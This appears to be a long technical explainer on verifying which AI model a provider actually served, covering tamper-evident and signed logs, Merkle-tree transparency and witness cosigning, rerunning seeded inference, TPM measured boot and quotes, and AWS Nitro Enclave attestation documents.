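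Forward security is useful when a provider starts out honest. If new managers take over in June and begin serving Model B, they can't alter the records from May as long as the software erased its keys, so an auditor can still date the change. However, anyone who checks the codes needs the secret key or the help of the trusted machine. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) introduced forward-secure schemes that anyone can verify, which suits a public audit better. These schemes also protect only the entries from before the compromise.

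### A signing key in separate hardware

A hardware security module stores keys and uses them internally, without releasing them to its host computer. If the provider keeps its signing key in one, neither a thief nor a dishonest employee can copy the key. But the module signs what the host sends it. If the host sends a record containing "Model A" while the graphics processor is running Model B, the module signs the record because it cannot check what the processor is running. If the module uses one long-lived signing key, it will also sign the rewritten chain from the earlier example, just as it would the original.

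Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, propose a design that does prevent the rewriting. They adapt SealFS, a file system for tamper-evident logs, and assume that the attacker controls the whole host but can't extract the module's secrets. Before logging starts, the module generates a long random key and someone stores a copy elsewhere for later verification. For each new record, the module then:

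1. reads the next unused piece of the key and overwrites it with random data;
2. computes an authentication code over the record, its length and its position in the log;
3. erases its working copy of that piece and returns the code.

To change record 200, the operator would need that record's piece of the key, which no longer exists on its premises. This protection holds even if the operator has controlled the host from the start, so it is stronger than erasing keys in software. Someone else, such as the auditor, must hold the stored copy of the key. The key also has to be long. With 32-byte pieces, logging one record a second uses about 2.8 megabytes of key a day. Abela and colleagues suggest a variant that saves space by deriving new keys from old ones.

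The operator can still submit a false record the first time. It can also delay sending records to the module until it has decided what they should contain, because nothing in this design makes the module check the time. SealFS guarantees the log from start-up until the attacker gains full control, but a dishonest operator has full control at start-up. Some hardware avoids the problem with keys that sign only reports of state the hardware has measured, so the host can't use them to sign a record of its own.

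### Missing records and two versions of the log

An operator can also leave Model B's answers out of the log. The hash chain will still verify, because it can reveal that a record was removed from the middle but not that an answer was never logged. Or the operator can keep two logs, showing each customer one that includes their own answers and the regulator one that omits Model B's.

Customers could catch an omission by looking for their own records in the published log, but with a plain chain they would have to download everything since the last published head. A Merkle tree, the structure Sentry uses for blocks of weights, makes the check cheap. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the hashes of four records. The log publishes one value, the root:

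$$R = H(H(a,b),\, H(c,d))$$

A customer whose record hashes to $c$ asks for a proof that the record is in the log. The operator sends $d$ and $H(a,b)$, and the customer computes $H(c,d)$ and then $R$. If the result equals the published root, the record is in the log. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so an hour's 3,600 records need 12 hashes and a million records need 20 hashes (640 bytes with SHA-256). A similarly short consistency proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order, with new records only at the end.

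The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the web certificates described in the previous section. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling aim to let anyone inspect both the certificates that authorities issue and the logs themselves. They intend browsers to eventually refuse certificates that are not in a log, which would force authorities to log them all.

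Customers of AI services could copy that rule and refuse any answer that comes without proof of a log entry. The operator could then leave out only the answers given to customers who don't check. Making the log public helps expose false certificate entries because a company that finds a certificate for its domain knows whether it asked for it. But a customer who finds "answer 17, Model A" in a public log doesn't know whether Model A produced that answer, and neither does anyone else outside the provider.

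Honest operators also lose records. NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its local buffer fills up, so that an agent never has to wait for the logger. In tests it captured every expected call to a model and to the tools it monitors, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios called for, mainly because it doesn't yet record some types of event. A dishonest provider could pass off deliberate gaps as losses of this kind, so a contract would need to specify how many records may go missing.

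### Witnesses outside the company

Merkle trees also help expose a split view, in which an operator shows different logs to different people. According to *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, a draft of the Certificate Transparency standard, readers can detect this efficiently by comparing tree roots and consistency proofs. They can also detect when an operator promises to include an entry but leaves it out, and prove the omission to others.

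But readers have to compare roots themselves, and a customer in Lisbon has no reason to be in touch with a regulator in Ottawa. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that Certificate Transparency called for readers to exchange roots but left the method to later work. Syta and colleagues supplied a method called witness cosigning, which NovaFabric adopts. Several independent organisations, called witnesses, sign each new root. If they sign only after checking that the new log extends the one they signed before, and customers accept only roots with enough signatures, the operator can't maintain two logs without deceiving or corrupting several witnesses at once.

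Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar scheme for groups of machines. Each machine sends the current head of its chain to others, which write it into their own logs. To rewrite one log, an attacker would have to rewrite all the logs that contain its heads. A provider that owns all the machines can do that, so at least some must belong to someone else.

Witnesses receive hashes, which let them confirm that a log grew by 3,600 entries this hour and that yesterday's entries are unchanged. Like the customer, they cannot see what runs on the graphics processor, so they will all sign the log even if the operator writes "Model A" into every record while running Model B.

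### AEX, a signed record for each answer

Ordinary AI services don't send customers signed records. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a way to add them without changing how the services work, and cites the audit of resellers by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues as a reason. AEX adds one field to the answer, which most services send in a text format called JSON. The field contains a hash of the request, a hash of the answer and a signature over both. Guan calls it an attestation, although producing it requires no hardware measurement.

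A gateway between the customer and the model may rearrange a request without changing its meaning, but this would still change the hash. AEX therefore puts the data into a standard form before hashing it. The customer also chooses whether the signature covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, AEX records which of those fields were absent, so the hashes will no longer match if a gateway adds one of them, such as a limit on the answer's length.

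Most chat services send an answer in pieces as the model generates it, and AEX links the pieces in a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels and the hash of any approved rewriting of the request, the chain is:

$$c_0 = H(q), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1},\, H(i, p_i))$$

Here $q$ is the hash of the request and $p_i$ is the $i$-th piece of the answer. The signature on the last value covers the order and number of the pieces, so the customer can tell if someone cut the answer short or inserted a sentence. Because the chain starts from the request, nobody can attach the signed answer to a different question.

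Companies between the customer and the AI service sometimes change text for good reasons, such as removing personal data. AEX lets each of them sign a receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. A customer can also send a random number for the service to include in the signed field, which helps show that the record is fresh. If the customer marks the signature as required, a service that can't provide one should return an error. Guan tested a prototype on a single computer with a simulated model, and checking a simple signed answer took about half a millisecond. Nobody has yet shown how AEX performs in a commercial service, but the computation that signatures require is unlikely to be the obstacle.

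AEX could expose some dishonest resellers. Suppose a reseller claims to pass questions on to Model A's developer but runs Model B on a rented machine instead. The reseller can't produce the developer's signature, because the developer is an outside party that signs with its own key and it never handled the request. A customer who requires that signature on the whole request, including the model name, should notice the substitution.

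That advantage disappears when the provider itself is the suspect. Guan lists the exact model weights and the absence of hidden instructions among the things AEX doesn't prove. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that this signer vouched for this pairing of request and answer. Guan explicitly leaves the question of which model ran to output tests and hardware attestation.

### Running logged answers again

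One way to catch a false record using the log itself is to repeat the computation. Models choose their tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which come from a starting number called the seed. If the log includes the seed, someone with Model A's weights can rerun the request and check whether Model A produces the same tokens.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops such a check for a different threat, an intruder who has taken over a company's model server and smuggles the weights out by hiding them in ordinary answers. A trusted gateway logs every request, answer and seed. A separate trusted server reruns a random sample with the real model and looks for tokens that the model was unlikely to produce. Rounding can make identical runs differ slightly, so the method estimates how much variation is normal. With a model of 30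 billion weights, the check left the intruder less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to carry hidden data, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200.

The same check would also detect substitution, because an answer from Model B would contain many tokens that Model A wouldn't have chosen with that seed. Rinberg and colleagues report that a closely related method distinguished 4-bit copies from originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens, far better than output tests without seeds. Checking an answer is also typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, since the model can process a finished text in parallel.

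Nor does an auditor have to rerun everything. If a fraction $p$ of the records are false and the auditor picks $n$ at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1%, rerunning about 460 records gives a 99% chance of detection. The operator must not be able to predict which records the auditor will pick, and the auditor needs their full text, because a record can't be rerun from its hash.

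Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on the log. They assume it is secure and append-only, and that it records every request, answer and seed. They describe how an attacker could get around a weaker log by leaving out some answers, altering entries later, or logging the answer the real model would have given while sending a different one. To counter these attacks, they suggest Merkle trees, a signing key that exists only on a trusted logging device, and copies of old hashes on many separate systems.

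Those remedies suit a company defending itself against an intruder, because the company can put the logging device beyond the intruder's reach. In the example, the cheating company owns the logging device. It could send the customer Model B's answer and log what Model A would have said. The customer can catch this by comparing the text they received with the logged hash, which is one reason to want a signed record with every answer. If Model A's weights are secret, only the provider or someone it has given access can rerun the model. A log kept by attested code would be harder to falsify, but the trust would then come from the attestation.

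### Where signed logs are worth having

Most disputes involve a provider that didn't set out to cheat, and a signed log can help settle them. A customer may claim that Model A recommended a dangerous dose, and the provider may not know whether it did. If the customer has a signed record whose hash matches the text, the provider can't plausibly deny sending it. If the customer has altered the text, the hash won't match, which clears an honest provider. Neither side could use a TLS session to prove what the provider sent.

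Signed logs also protect an honest company from its own staff and from intruders. An employee who misrouted a day's traffic to Model B can't edit the record without detection if an outside witness already has the head of the chain. And if the company discovers in March that a faulty setting sent some customers to last year's release, an accurate log lets it find the affected answers and refund the customers. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that such rules presuppose records an outsider can check.

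A signed log has some value even when a dishonest provider signs false entries. A provider that names "Model A" only on its price list can blame a misunderstanding if caught. But if it signed "Model A" beside answer 17, and a rerun, a leaked email or a former engineer later shows that Model B gave that answer, the customer has a dated false statement from the provider about what they bought.

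## How does a TPM tie a signature to the software a machine loaded?

All the signatures so far come from keys that sign whatever the provider sends them, so a false record gets a valid signature. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds a more limited key, which it uses to sign reports of its own registers. These registers record the software a machine has loaded, and software can add to them but can't rewrite them. If the provider starts a machine with Model B's software, it shouldn't be able to get a signed report that the machine loaded Model A's.

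The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, publishes the TPM standard. According to TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a TPM keeps its state separate from the machine it reports on, and the two interact only through a fixed set of commands. Some TPMs are chips with their own processor and memory. Others are programs that run on the main processor in a protected mode. Cloud companies also offer virtual TPMs, such as AWS's NitroTPM.

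### Measured boot

A computer starts up in stages, with each program starting the next. Suppose the provider's machine starts with the firmware, which prepares the hardware, then runs the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and then the serving program, which runs the model. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM before running that next program.

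The TPM combines each measurement $m$ with the current value of a platform configuration register (PCR):

$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{old}},\, m)$$

This operation is called extending the register. Apart from a reset, it is the only way to change a PCR. It uses the same formula as the hash chain in the previous section. The operator could recompute that chain from any earlier link, but the TPM holds the PCR's current value and has no command to set it back by one step.

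Let $m_F$, $m_K$ and $m_A$ be the measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the serving program for Model A. The register starts at zero and goes through three values:

$$P_1 = H(0, m_F), \quad P_2 = H(P_1, m_K), \quad P_3 = H(P_2, m_A)$$

If the kernel starts the serving program for Model B instead, the last step uses $m_B$ and gives a different value, $P_3' = H(P_2, m_B)$. This example uses one register for simplicity, but a TPM has 24 of them, and real machines spread their measurements over several.

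The first instructions the processor runs after a reset measure the firmware, but nothing measures those instructions. TCG (2025) states that the part of a machine that collects measurements can't measure itself. A verifier therefore has to trust the first instructions, usually because the computer's manufacturer vouches for them. TCG calls such a component a root of trust, meaning one that people have to trust because they couldn't detect its misbehaviour.

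### Why the operator can't correct the register

In this simplified example, instead of hashing, the TPM multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The measurements are 12 for the firmware, 30 for the kernel, 45 for Model A's serving program and 66 for Model B's.

| Measurements, in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| Firmware 12, kernel 30, program for A 45 | 12, 14, **43** |
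| Kernel 30, firmware 12, program for A 45 | 30, 22, **99** |
| Firmware 12, kernel 30, program for B 66 | 12, 14, **64** |

The first two rows contain the same three measurements in different orders, so they end in different values. Order matters because a program can interfere with whatever starts after it. For example, a security policy that stops other software from changing the serving program does little good if the kernel loads the policy after the program has been changed. If the register added up its measurements, the verifier couldn't tell which came first.

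In the last row the machine has loaded the program for Model B, and the register holds 64. The operator wants 43. With the toy formula it can get there by sending one more measurement, 95, because 7 × 64 + 95 = 543, which ends in 43. With a real hash function, the operator would have to find an $x$ such that

$$H(P_3', x) = P_3$$

With SHA-256, that would take around $2^{256}$ guesses. The operator can spoil the register by adding more measurements, but it can't repair it.

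The operator could reset the register by restarting the machine, but then the measuring starts again from the first instructions. Software can reset some other registers while the machine is running, if the rules for that type of computer allow it. If one of those registers held the measurement of the serving program, the operator could load Model B's program, reset the register and enter Model A's measurement. The verifier therefore needs to know which register holds the measurement and who can reset it.

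The operator could instead modify the kernel to send $m_A$ to the TPM and then start the program for Model B. But the firmware measures the kernel before running it, so the modified kernel changes $P_2$ and everything after it. To hide the modified kernel, the operator would need modified firmware, which the first instructions would measure. Hiding each change requires changing the stage before it, until the operator has to change the root of trust or attack the hardware.

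### Two keys and an exchange

The register is useful to a distant verifier only if they know that its value came from a real TPM. This takes two keys.

The TPM derives its endorsement key from a secret seed that is effectively unique to that TPM. The manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the public half, certifying that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. Without a certificate from someone the verifier trusts, the verifier can't distinguish the key from one made in ordinary software. The TPM usually uses the endorsement key to decrypt data, not to sign it. TCG discourages using the key everywhere as an identity, because observers could then link all of a device's activity.

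An attestation key signs the reports. Anyone allowed to create keys on a TPM can make one, so the verifier needs evidence that the attestation key is in the same TPM as a certified endorsement key. TCG describes an exchange with a certifier that provides this evidence. The certifier may be a certificate authority for attestation keys or the verifier itself.

1. The provider's machine creates an attestation key in the TPM. It sends the certifier the key's public half, a list of the key's properties and the endorsement key's certificate.
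2. The certifier checks the certificate back to the manufacturer. It also checks that the listed properties restrict what the key can sign and prevent anyone from copying it to another device.
3. The certifier picks a random number and encrypts it so that only the private endorsement key can recover it. It ties the encrypted number to a hash of the attestation key's public half and properties.
4. The TPM decrypts the number but releases it only if it has loaded the attestation key that matches this hash.
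5. The provider returns the number, and the certifier issues a certificate for the attestation key.

If the provider makes a key in ordinary software and sends it with a real TPM's endorsement certificate, the TPM holds no key that matches the hash in step 4, so the provider never gets the number. The provider could first import the software key into the TPM, but an imported key can't have the property that marks a key as created in the TPM and impossible to copy. If the provider lists that property anyway, the hash won't match the imported key.

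A genuine TPM could still be in a different machine from the one the customer is paying for. According to TCG's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), this exchange doesn't establish that the TPM is the expected one in the expected device. Establishing that requires a platform certificate, in which the issuer, typically the computer's manufacturer, vouches that a particular TPM is physically part of a particular machine.

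The current TPM standard is version 185, released in March 2026 (TCG, *TPM 2.0 Library*). It adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers for both endorsement and attestation keys (TCG, *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks*, 2026).

### A certified key that can't sign a false report

Like the chain behind the provider's web certificate, this chain ends in a company's certificate, so the verifier has to trust the TPM's manufacturer. But the provider can use its web key to sign any statement it likes, while the attestation key can sign a report of the registers only if the TPM produced the report.

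The standard enforces this with a fixed marker at the start of every report that the TPM makes about its own state. An attestation key can also sign data from outside, but the TPM must first hash the data itself and check how it begins. The TPM issues a ticket for the hash only if the data doesn't start with the marker, and the key can't sign the hash without that ticket. The ticket is necessary because the key signs only a hash, which doesn't reveal how the original data began.

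Suppose the provider has loaded the program for Model B. It can still have the TPM sign the sentence "Model A gave answer 17" and get a valid signature from a certified attestation key. The verifier should reject this as evidence because the signed data doesn't start with the marker. If the provider writes a false report that starts with the marker and contains $P_3$, the TPM won't sign it. If the provider requests a real report, the TPM signs one that contains $P_3'$.

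A hardware security module, by contrast, would sign the false report. A TPM can also hold ordinary signing keys, and TCG warns that people can forge reports with them. The certifier must therefore check the key's properties in step 2, or it could certify a key that is held in a genuine TPM but signs whatever the provider sends.

### Checking a quote

A quote is a signed report of PCR values. To get one, the verifier sends the provider's machine a list of registers and a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM hashes the selected registers together and puts the result in a report with the marker, the nonce and the list. It then signs the report with the attestation key.

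The verifier first checks the attestation key's certificate, the signature and the marker. Together these show that a genuine TPM made the quote. The verifier then checks that the nonce matches the one it sent, so the provider can't replay an old quote.

The verifier next needs the register values, which the provider's software has to send separately because a TPM 2.0 quote contains only a hash of the selected registers. If the provider sends $P_3$ when the register holds $P_3'$, the verifier's recomputed hash won't match the one in the quote. The check can also fail when the provider is honest, if a register changes between the quote and the reading. TCG suggests reading the registers before and after the quote, or having the machine check the match itself and repeat the quote if it fails.

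A PCR value is a single number that may combine hundreds of measurements. The machine therefore also keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists the measurements one by one. The operator can edit this file, but the verifier starts from the register's initial value, extends it with each measurement in the log and compares the result with the quoted register. For a machine that loaded Model B's program, the true log gives:

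$$H(H(H(0, m_F), m_K), m_B) = P_3'$$

If the operator replaces $m_B$ with $m_A$ in the log, the same calculation gives $P_3$, which doesn't match. The operator may be able to change the text beside an entry, for example by labelling $m_B$ "server for Model A", without changing any measurement, so the verifier should identify the program by its hash, not its label.

Finally, the verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, the measurement that approved software should produce. The standard allows a machine to be in any state, including an undesirable one, as long as it reports that state accurately, and leaves the verifier to judge that state. The TPM will therefore sign a quote even for a machine that runs Model B.

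The reference values, like Model A's hash, have to come from someone other than the provider, such as an auditor who has read the program's code, built it and hashed the result.

TCG also describes recording a program's signer instead of its hash. This makes updates easier, because a new version from the same company needs no new reference value. But it would be a poor choice here, since the provider may have signed the serving programs for both models, and the register would then hold the same value whichever program the machine loaded.

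A TPM can also make a key usable only while certain registers hold certain values. If the provider's log-signing key were locked to $P_3$, a machine that had loaded the program for Model B couldn't use it. A signature from the key would be indirect evidence of what the machine had loaded, to a verifier who knew about the lock. But the lock doesn't check the records, so if the verifier had mistakenly approved a serving program that writes false records, that program could still get them signed.

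### Who checks, and who relies on the result

The customer who pays for Model A will rarely replay an event log. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), published by the body that develops internet standards, divides attestation into roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier judges the evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to make a decision. In the example, these could be the provider's machine, an auditor and the customer. An endorser, such as the TPM's manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements.

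The verdict can reach the customer in two ways. In the passport model, the provider's machine sends its quote to the auditor, gets a verdict back and shows it to customers. In the background-check model, the customer receives the quote, passes it to the auditor and gets the verdict directly. The passport model suits a service with many customers because one verdict can serve them all. But the machine may store its verdict, so a provider could get one, restart with the program for Model B and keep showing the old verdict. Customers would need verdicts that expire quickly or a way to tell when the machine has restarted.

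Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, values the architecture because it separates the party that judges the evidence from the machine under examination. But RFC 9334 allows one party to take several roles. A provider could both run the verifier and supply the reference values, and its customers would again have to trust the provider's own account. The separation has to come from a contract, a regulator or the customer's own choice of auditor.

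### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov also built a small test of a TPM quote that covers a model. The test concerns AI agents and what he calls an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The agent's own software writes the record, so it has the same weakness as any signed log.

Sokolov used a software emulator instead of a physical TPM, on a single developer's workstation. A simulated boot extended PCRs 0 to 3, with a labelled digest in PCR 3 standing in for a hash of the model's files. Sokolov then wrote an artificial record, hashed its outcome and combined the hash with a fresh nonce. Sokolov put the combined value in the part of the quote reserved for the verifier's data, so the attestation key's signature covered the outcome as well as the registers.

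A small program played the verifier. It checked the signature and the nonce and compared the PCRs with values saved from a good run. Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing: good registers, fresh nonce | Attested |
| B | PCR 3 extended with a different digest, to represent another model | Contested: valid signature, wrong registers |
| C | The quote from case A presented in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
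| Binding | A forged outcome presented with the quote from case A | Rejected |

Sokolov emphasises case B most, in which the record looks fine but there is a discrepancy in the registers. The full scheme combines one of three platform verdicts (Attested, Contested or Expired) with one of three permission verdicts (Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate). The experiment covered only three of the nine combinations because the artificial record was always authorised.

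The paper is frank about its limits and lists five:

- An emulated TPM can demonstrate the protocol, but it provides no hardware guarantee.
- The verifier program didn't check manufacturers' endorsements or use the standard formats for reference values and results.
- The record was artificial and did not come from a real agent.
- The match between Sokolov's verdicts and the categories in the draft standards is provisional.
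- Each verdict had only one test. The Expired verdict should also cover lapsed certificates, for instance, but Sokolov tried only an old quote. The test of a swapped model changed a digest without measuring any actual model.

The last caveat matters most for the example, because a dishonest provider could load Model B and send the TPM Model A's digest. PCR 3 would then hold the right value, and this verifier would return "Attested". Sokolov didn't test that attack. In case B, he swapped the digest itself, so the register changed, as the extend formula guarantees. Stopping the attack requires the earlier stages to measure the real model files, which, as he acknowledges, not all deployments do. The experiment shows that existing tools can put a digest for a model, a nonce and an outcome under one signature, and that a verifier can tell the failures apart.

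Sokolov also considers models that choose their tokens at random. The signature still ties the recorded outcome to the quoted registers, but for an auditor to reproduce the answer, the machine would also have to measure the sampling settings and the random-number generator's starting state.

### The TPM records only what it receives

As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself. Another component has to send them. The TPM doesn't read the disk, main memory or graphics processor, so it would accept $m_A$ from a machine that had never stored Model A.

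In the three-stage example, the kernel measures the serving program, but an ordinary measured boot may stop at the kernel. If nothing sends the TPM a measurement of the serving program, two machines with the same firmware and kernel will have the same register values, even if one serves Model A and the other Model B. Both machines' quotes will pass every check, and neither will contain any information about the model.

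Linux can continue the chain with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that measures files while the system is running and extends a PCR with the results. Depending on its policy, IMA can cover programs, shared libraries and configuration files. On the provider's machine, the event log could then contain hashes of the serving program and the other files the policy names. The log may not cover the weights, however, and a program with the approved hash can still open Model B's files.

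*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keylime, an existing open-source system, uses IMA. An agent on each machine collects the file measurements and requests quotes from the TPM. A registrar and a verifier run on another machine. The registrar checks that the attestation key belongs to the certified TPM, and the verifier evaluates the evidence and raises an alarm if a machine is no longer in a trusted state.

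Checking every file can raise false alarms and still miss attacks. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made honest machines fail attestation. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection by IMA. According to Sasaki and colleagues, policies that update automatically reduced both problems, but the machines still needed constant online monitoring. False alarms would also let a dishonest provider blame a real mismatch on a recent update.

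### After the program has started

A measurement describes a program at the moment the system loads it. If someone changes the program in memory afterwards, the PCR stays the same. Suppose the provider starts the approved firmware, kernel and serving program, and every stage measures the next one correctly. An administrator then attaches a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing running programs, and uses it to redirect the customers' requests to Model B on another machine. The next quote will still have a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the PCR values the verifier expects.

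IMA might record the debugger when the administrator starts it, if IMA's policy covers that program. But IMA is part of the kernel, so someone who can alter the running kernel can stop IMA from reporting. The TPM would then keep the earlier measurements but receive no accurate new ones.

Sasaki and colleagues deal with this in their design, which checks that an approved application is the one calling code in a protected area of the processor. A background program hashes the application's code at every such call, not only at start-up. Linux security rules let only this program use the TPM functions involved, and IMA measures the files that contain those rules. The design still assumes that nobody can change the running kernel or interfere with the background program, and it excludes attacks that exploit flaws in the trusted software. These assumptions are reasonable when the suspect is a customer's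 application or an outside intruder, but harder to accept when it is the administrator.

The TPM only stores and reports measurements, so it can't keep the administrator out. However, the verifier can require a system with no remote login, no debugger and no means of loading new kernel code, which leaves the administrator no way in. If measured files fix all of these settings, a quote will show whether the provider started the locked-down system or a less restricted one. The verifier still has to trust that the whole operating system, which is a lot of code, contains no flaw that would let the provider back in.

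## How does a Nitro Enclave attest the software inside it?

A Nitro Enclave is a machine that AWS offers to companies that rent its servers. Nobody can log in to it, so an administrator can't attach a debugger to a program running there. AWS's software measures what the enclave loads and signs a report of the measurements. If the provider in the example rents from AWS, the signature comes from AWS rather than from the company selling the answers.

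### A sealed part of a rented machine

AWS rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances. A provider that rents one can split off some of its memory and processor cores to form an enclave, a separate virtual machine with its own kernel. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no login. It exchanges data only with its parent instance, the one it was split from, through a local channel. Even users and programs with full administrator rights on the parent can't read the enclave's memory.

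The provider still controls everything around the enclave. It builds the image, the file the enclave starts from, and decides when the enclave starts and stops. Every question and answer passes through the parent, so the provider can delay, drop or redirect any message. It can also run up to four enclaves on one parent, with different software in each.

AWS's Nitro hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server among virtual machines, keeps the enclave and the parent apart. Two AWS employees explained its design in a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. AWS moved networking, storage and management onto separate cards with their own chips, so the hypervisor is small and does little beyond allocating processors and memory.

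A provider that rents an instance controls the software inside it but not the hypervisor underneath. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the hypervisor holds the enclave's registers and produces the signed report. This removes a weakness of measured boot, in which the TPM records whatever the machine's software sends it. Even if the provider rewrote the parent instance's whole operating system, it could not change the enclave's measurements or use the signing key.

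### The attestation document, field by field

AWS calls the signed report an attestation document. Only software inside the enclave can request one. Gonzalez, in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, puts its size at about 5 kilobytes without the optional fields. It contains:

| Field | Content | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Module ID | The hypervisor module that issued the document | AWS |
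| Timestamp | When the hypervisor created the document, in milliseconds | AWS |
| Digest | The hash function behind the registers, SHA-384 | AWS |
| PCRs | The enclave's measurements | The image and the parent instance |
| Certificate | The public key that verifies the signature | AWS |
| CA bundle | The certificates that link this one to AWS's root | AWS |
| Public key (optional) | A key whose private half stays in the enclave | The enclave's software |
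| User data (optional) | Anything the software wants to put under the signature | The enclave's software |
| Nonce (optional) | The verifier's fresh random number | The verifier, through the enclave's software |

AWS's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* explains what the optional fields are for. The nonce prevents replays, as in a TPM quote, provided that the verifier accepts each nonce only once and for a limited time. The public key lets the verifier encrypt data that only this enclave can read, or check signatures that the enclave makes later. User data can tie the document to a particular request or to an operation the enclave has completed. AWS's documents disagree on whether user data is limited to 512 or 1,024 bytes, but both limits leave enough room for a hash and not enough for a long answer.

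AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements:

| Register | What it measures | When the provider can know the value |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave image file | When it builds the image |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and the files it needs to boot | When it builds the image |
| PCR2 | The application | When it builds the image |
| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role, a named set of permissions in AWS | When it chooses the role |
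| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | After it launches the parent |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | When it builds a signed image |

If the provider builds one image for Model A's serving program and another for Model B's, PCR0 and PCR2 will differ between the images, but PCR1 may match because they can share a kernel. If the provider starts the second image, the hypervisor signs that image's values. The attestation document contains the register values themselves, while a TPM quote contains only a hash of them, so the verifier can compare each value directly with the one the build tool printed, without replaying an event log.

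PCR3 and PCR4 are simpler. Each starts at zero, and AWS extends it once with a piece of text:

$$\mathrm{PCR4} = H(0,\ \text{instance ID})$$

Here $H$ is SHA-384 and 0 stands for 48 zero bytes. Anyone who knows the rented machine's ID can compute the value. It identifies the machine the enclave belongs to, but it is the same whether the enclave contains the program for Model A or Model B.

AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together for flexibility. PCR8 stays the same when a company updates its image and signs the new one with the same certificate, and PCR3 stays the same when the enclave moves to another instance with the same role. This advice is sensible for a company checking its own enclaves, but following it would be a mistake for the customer in the example, because the provider assigns the role and could sign Model B's image too. The customer needs PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, with reference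 values from an independent source.

### Checking the document

A verifier that receives a document has to:

1. decode the file, which is in a compact binary format called CBOR, and check that all the required fields are there;
2. follow the certificates from the one in the document up to AWS's root certificate, checking that each is in date and that its key may be used for this purpose;
3. check the signature on the document with the public key in its certificate;
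4. check that the nonce is the one it sent;
5. compare the PCRs with the reference values.

AWS's validation guide covers the first three steps in detail. It leaves the last two to the verifier, because AWS doesn't know which nonce the verifier sent or which software the verifier approves.

In step 2, the verifier must use its own copy of the root certificate, because a forger could replace the copy included in the document. Rust Digger, a catalogue of Rust software packages, lists a testing library that makes attestation documents with any PCR values the user chooses and signs them with the user's own keys. The provider could use such a tool to produce a document with Model A's measurements. The document would have a valid signature and certificate chain, but the chain would end at the provider's root certificate. AWS publishes its root certificate with a fingerprint, a hash that a verifier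 can use to check its copy.

The root certificate lasts 30 years. The certificate that signs a document expires three hours after issue, according to Gonzalez. AWS tells verifiers to switch off the usual check for revoked certificates, so they rely on the signing certificate's short life to limit the use of a stolen key.

That makes the date check important, but Gonzalez's sample code disables it. He tells readers to make sure the certificate hasn't expired, and AWS's guide requires the same. A developer who copied the code without reading closely would accept a document from last month, when the provider really was running Model A, unless the nonce check failed.

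Certificate expiry causes a different problem in disputes. If an auditor examines the document for a January answer in March, its certificate will have expired long ago. The auditor can check that the certificate was valid at the document's timestamp, but someone who stole the signing key could set that timestamp to any time. A customer who may need the document later should get an outside timestamp on it at once, or have a witness log its hash.

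### All zeros

To debug an enclave, developers can start it in debug mode or attach a console to it. The hypervisor still issues attestation documents for such an enclave, but every PCR in them is zero. AWS warns that these documents can't be used for attestation.

The zeros are the same whatever the enclave loaded, so the programs for Model A and Model B would give identical measurements. A verifier that checks only the certificates, the signature and the nonce would accept the attestation document, because AWS did sign it and it is fresh. A verifier that also checks the measurements could make a different mistake if its staff took the reference values from an enclave that the provider demonstrated for them, without noticing that it was in debug mode. The verifier would then be comparing zeros with zeros, and the provider could pass the check with any model as long as it kept using debug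 mode.

The remedy is easy: reject any document in which PCR0, PCR1 or PCR2 consists only of zeros, whatever the list of reference values contains.

### Compared with a TPM quote

| | TPM quote | Nitro Enclave attestation document |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Each program measures the next and sends the result to the TPM | AWS's hypervisor measures the enclave |
| What is isolated | The TPM's keys and registers | The enclave's memory and processor cores |
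| Who holds the signing key | The TPM in the provider's machine | AWS's Nitro system |
| What is fixed at build time | The hash of each program; the final registers also depend on the machine's firmware and the order of loading | PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, and PCR8 if the provider signs the image |

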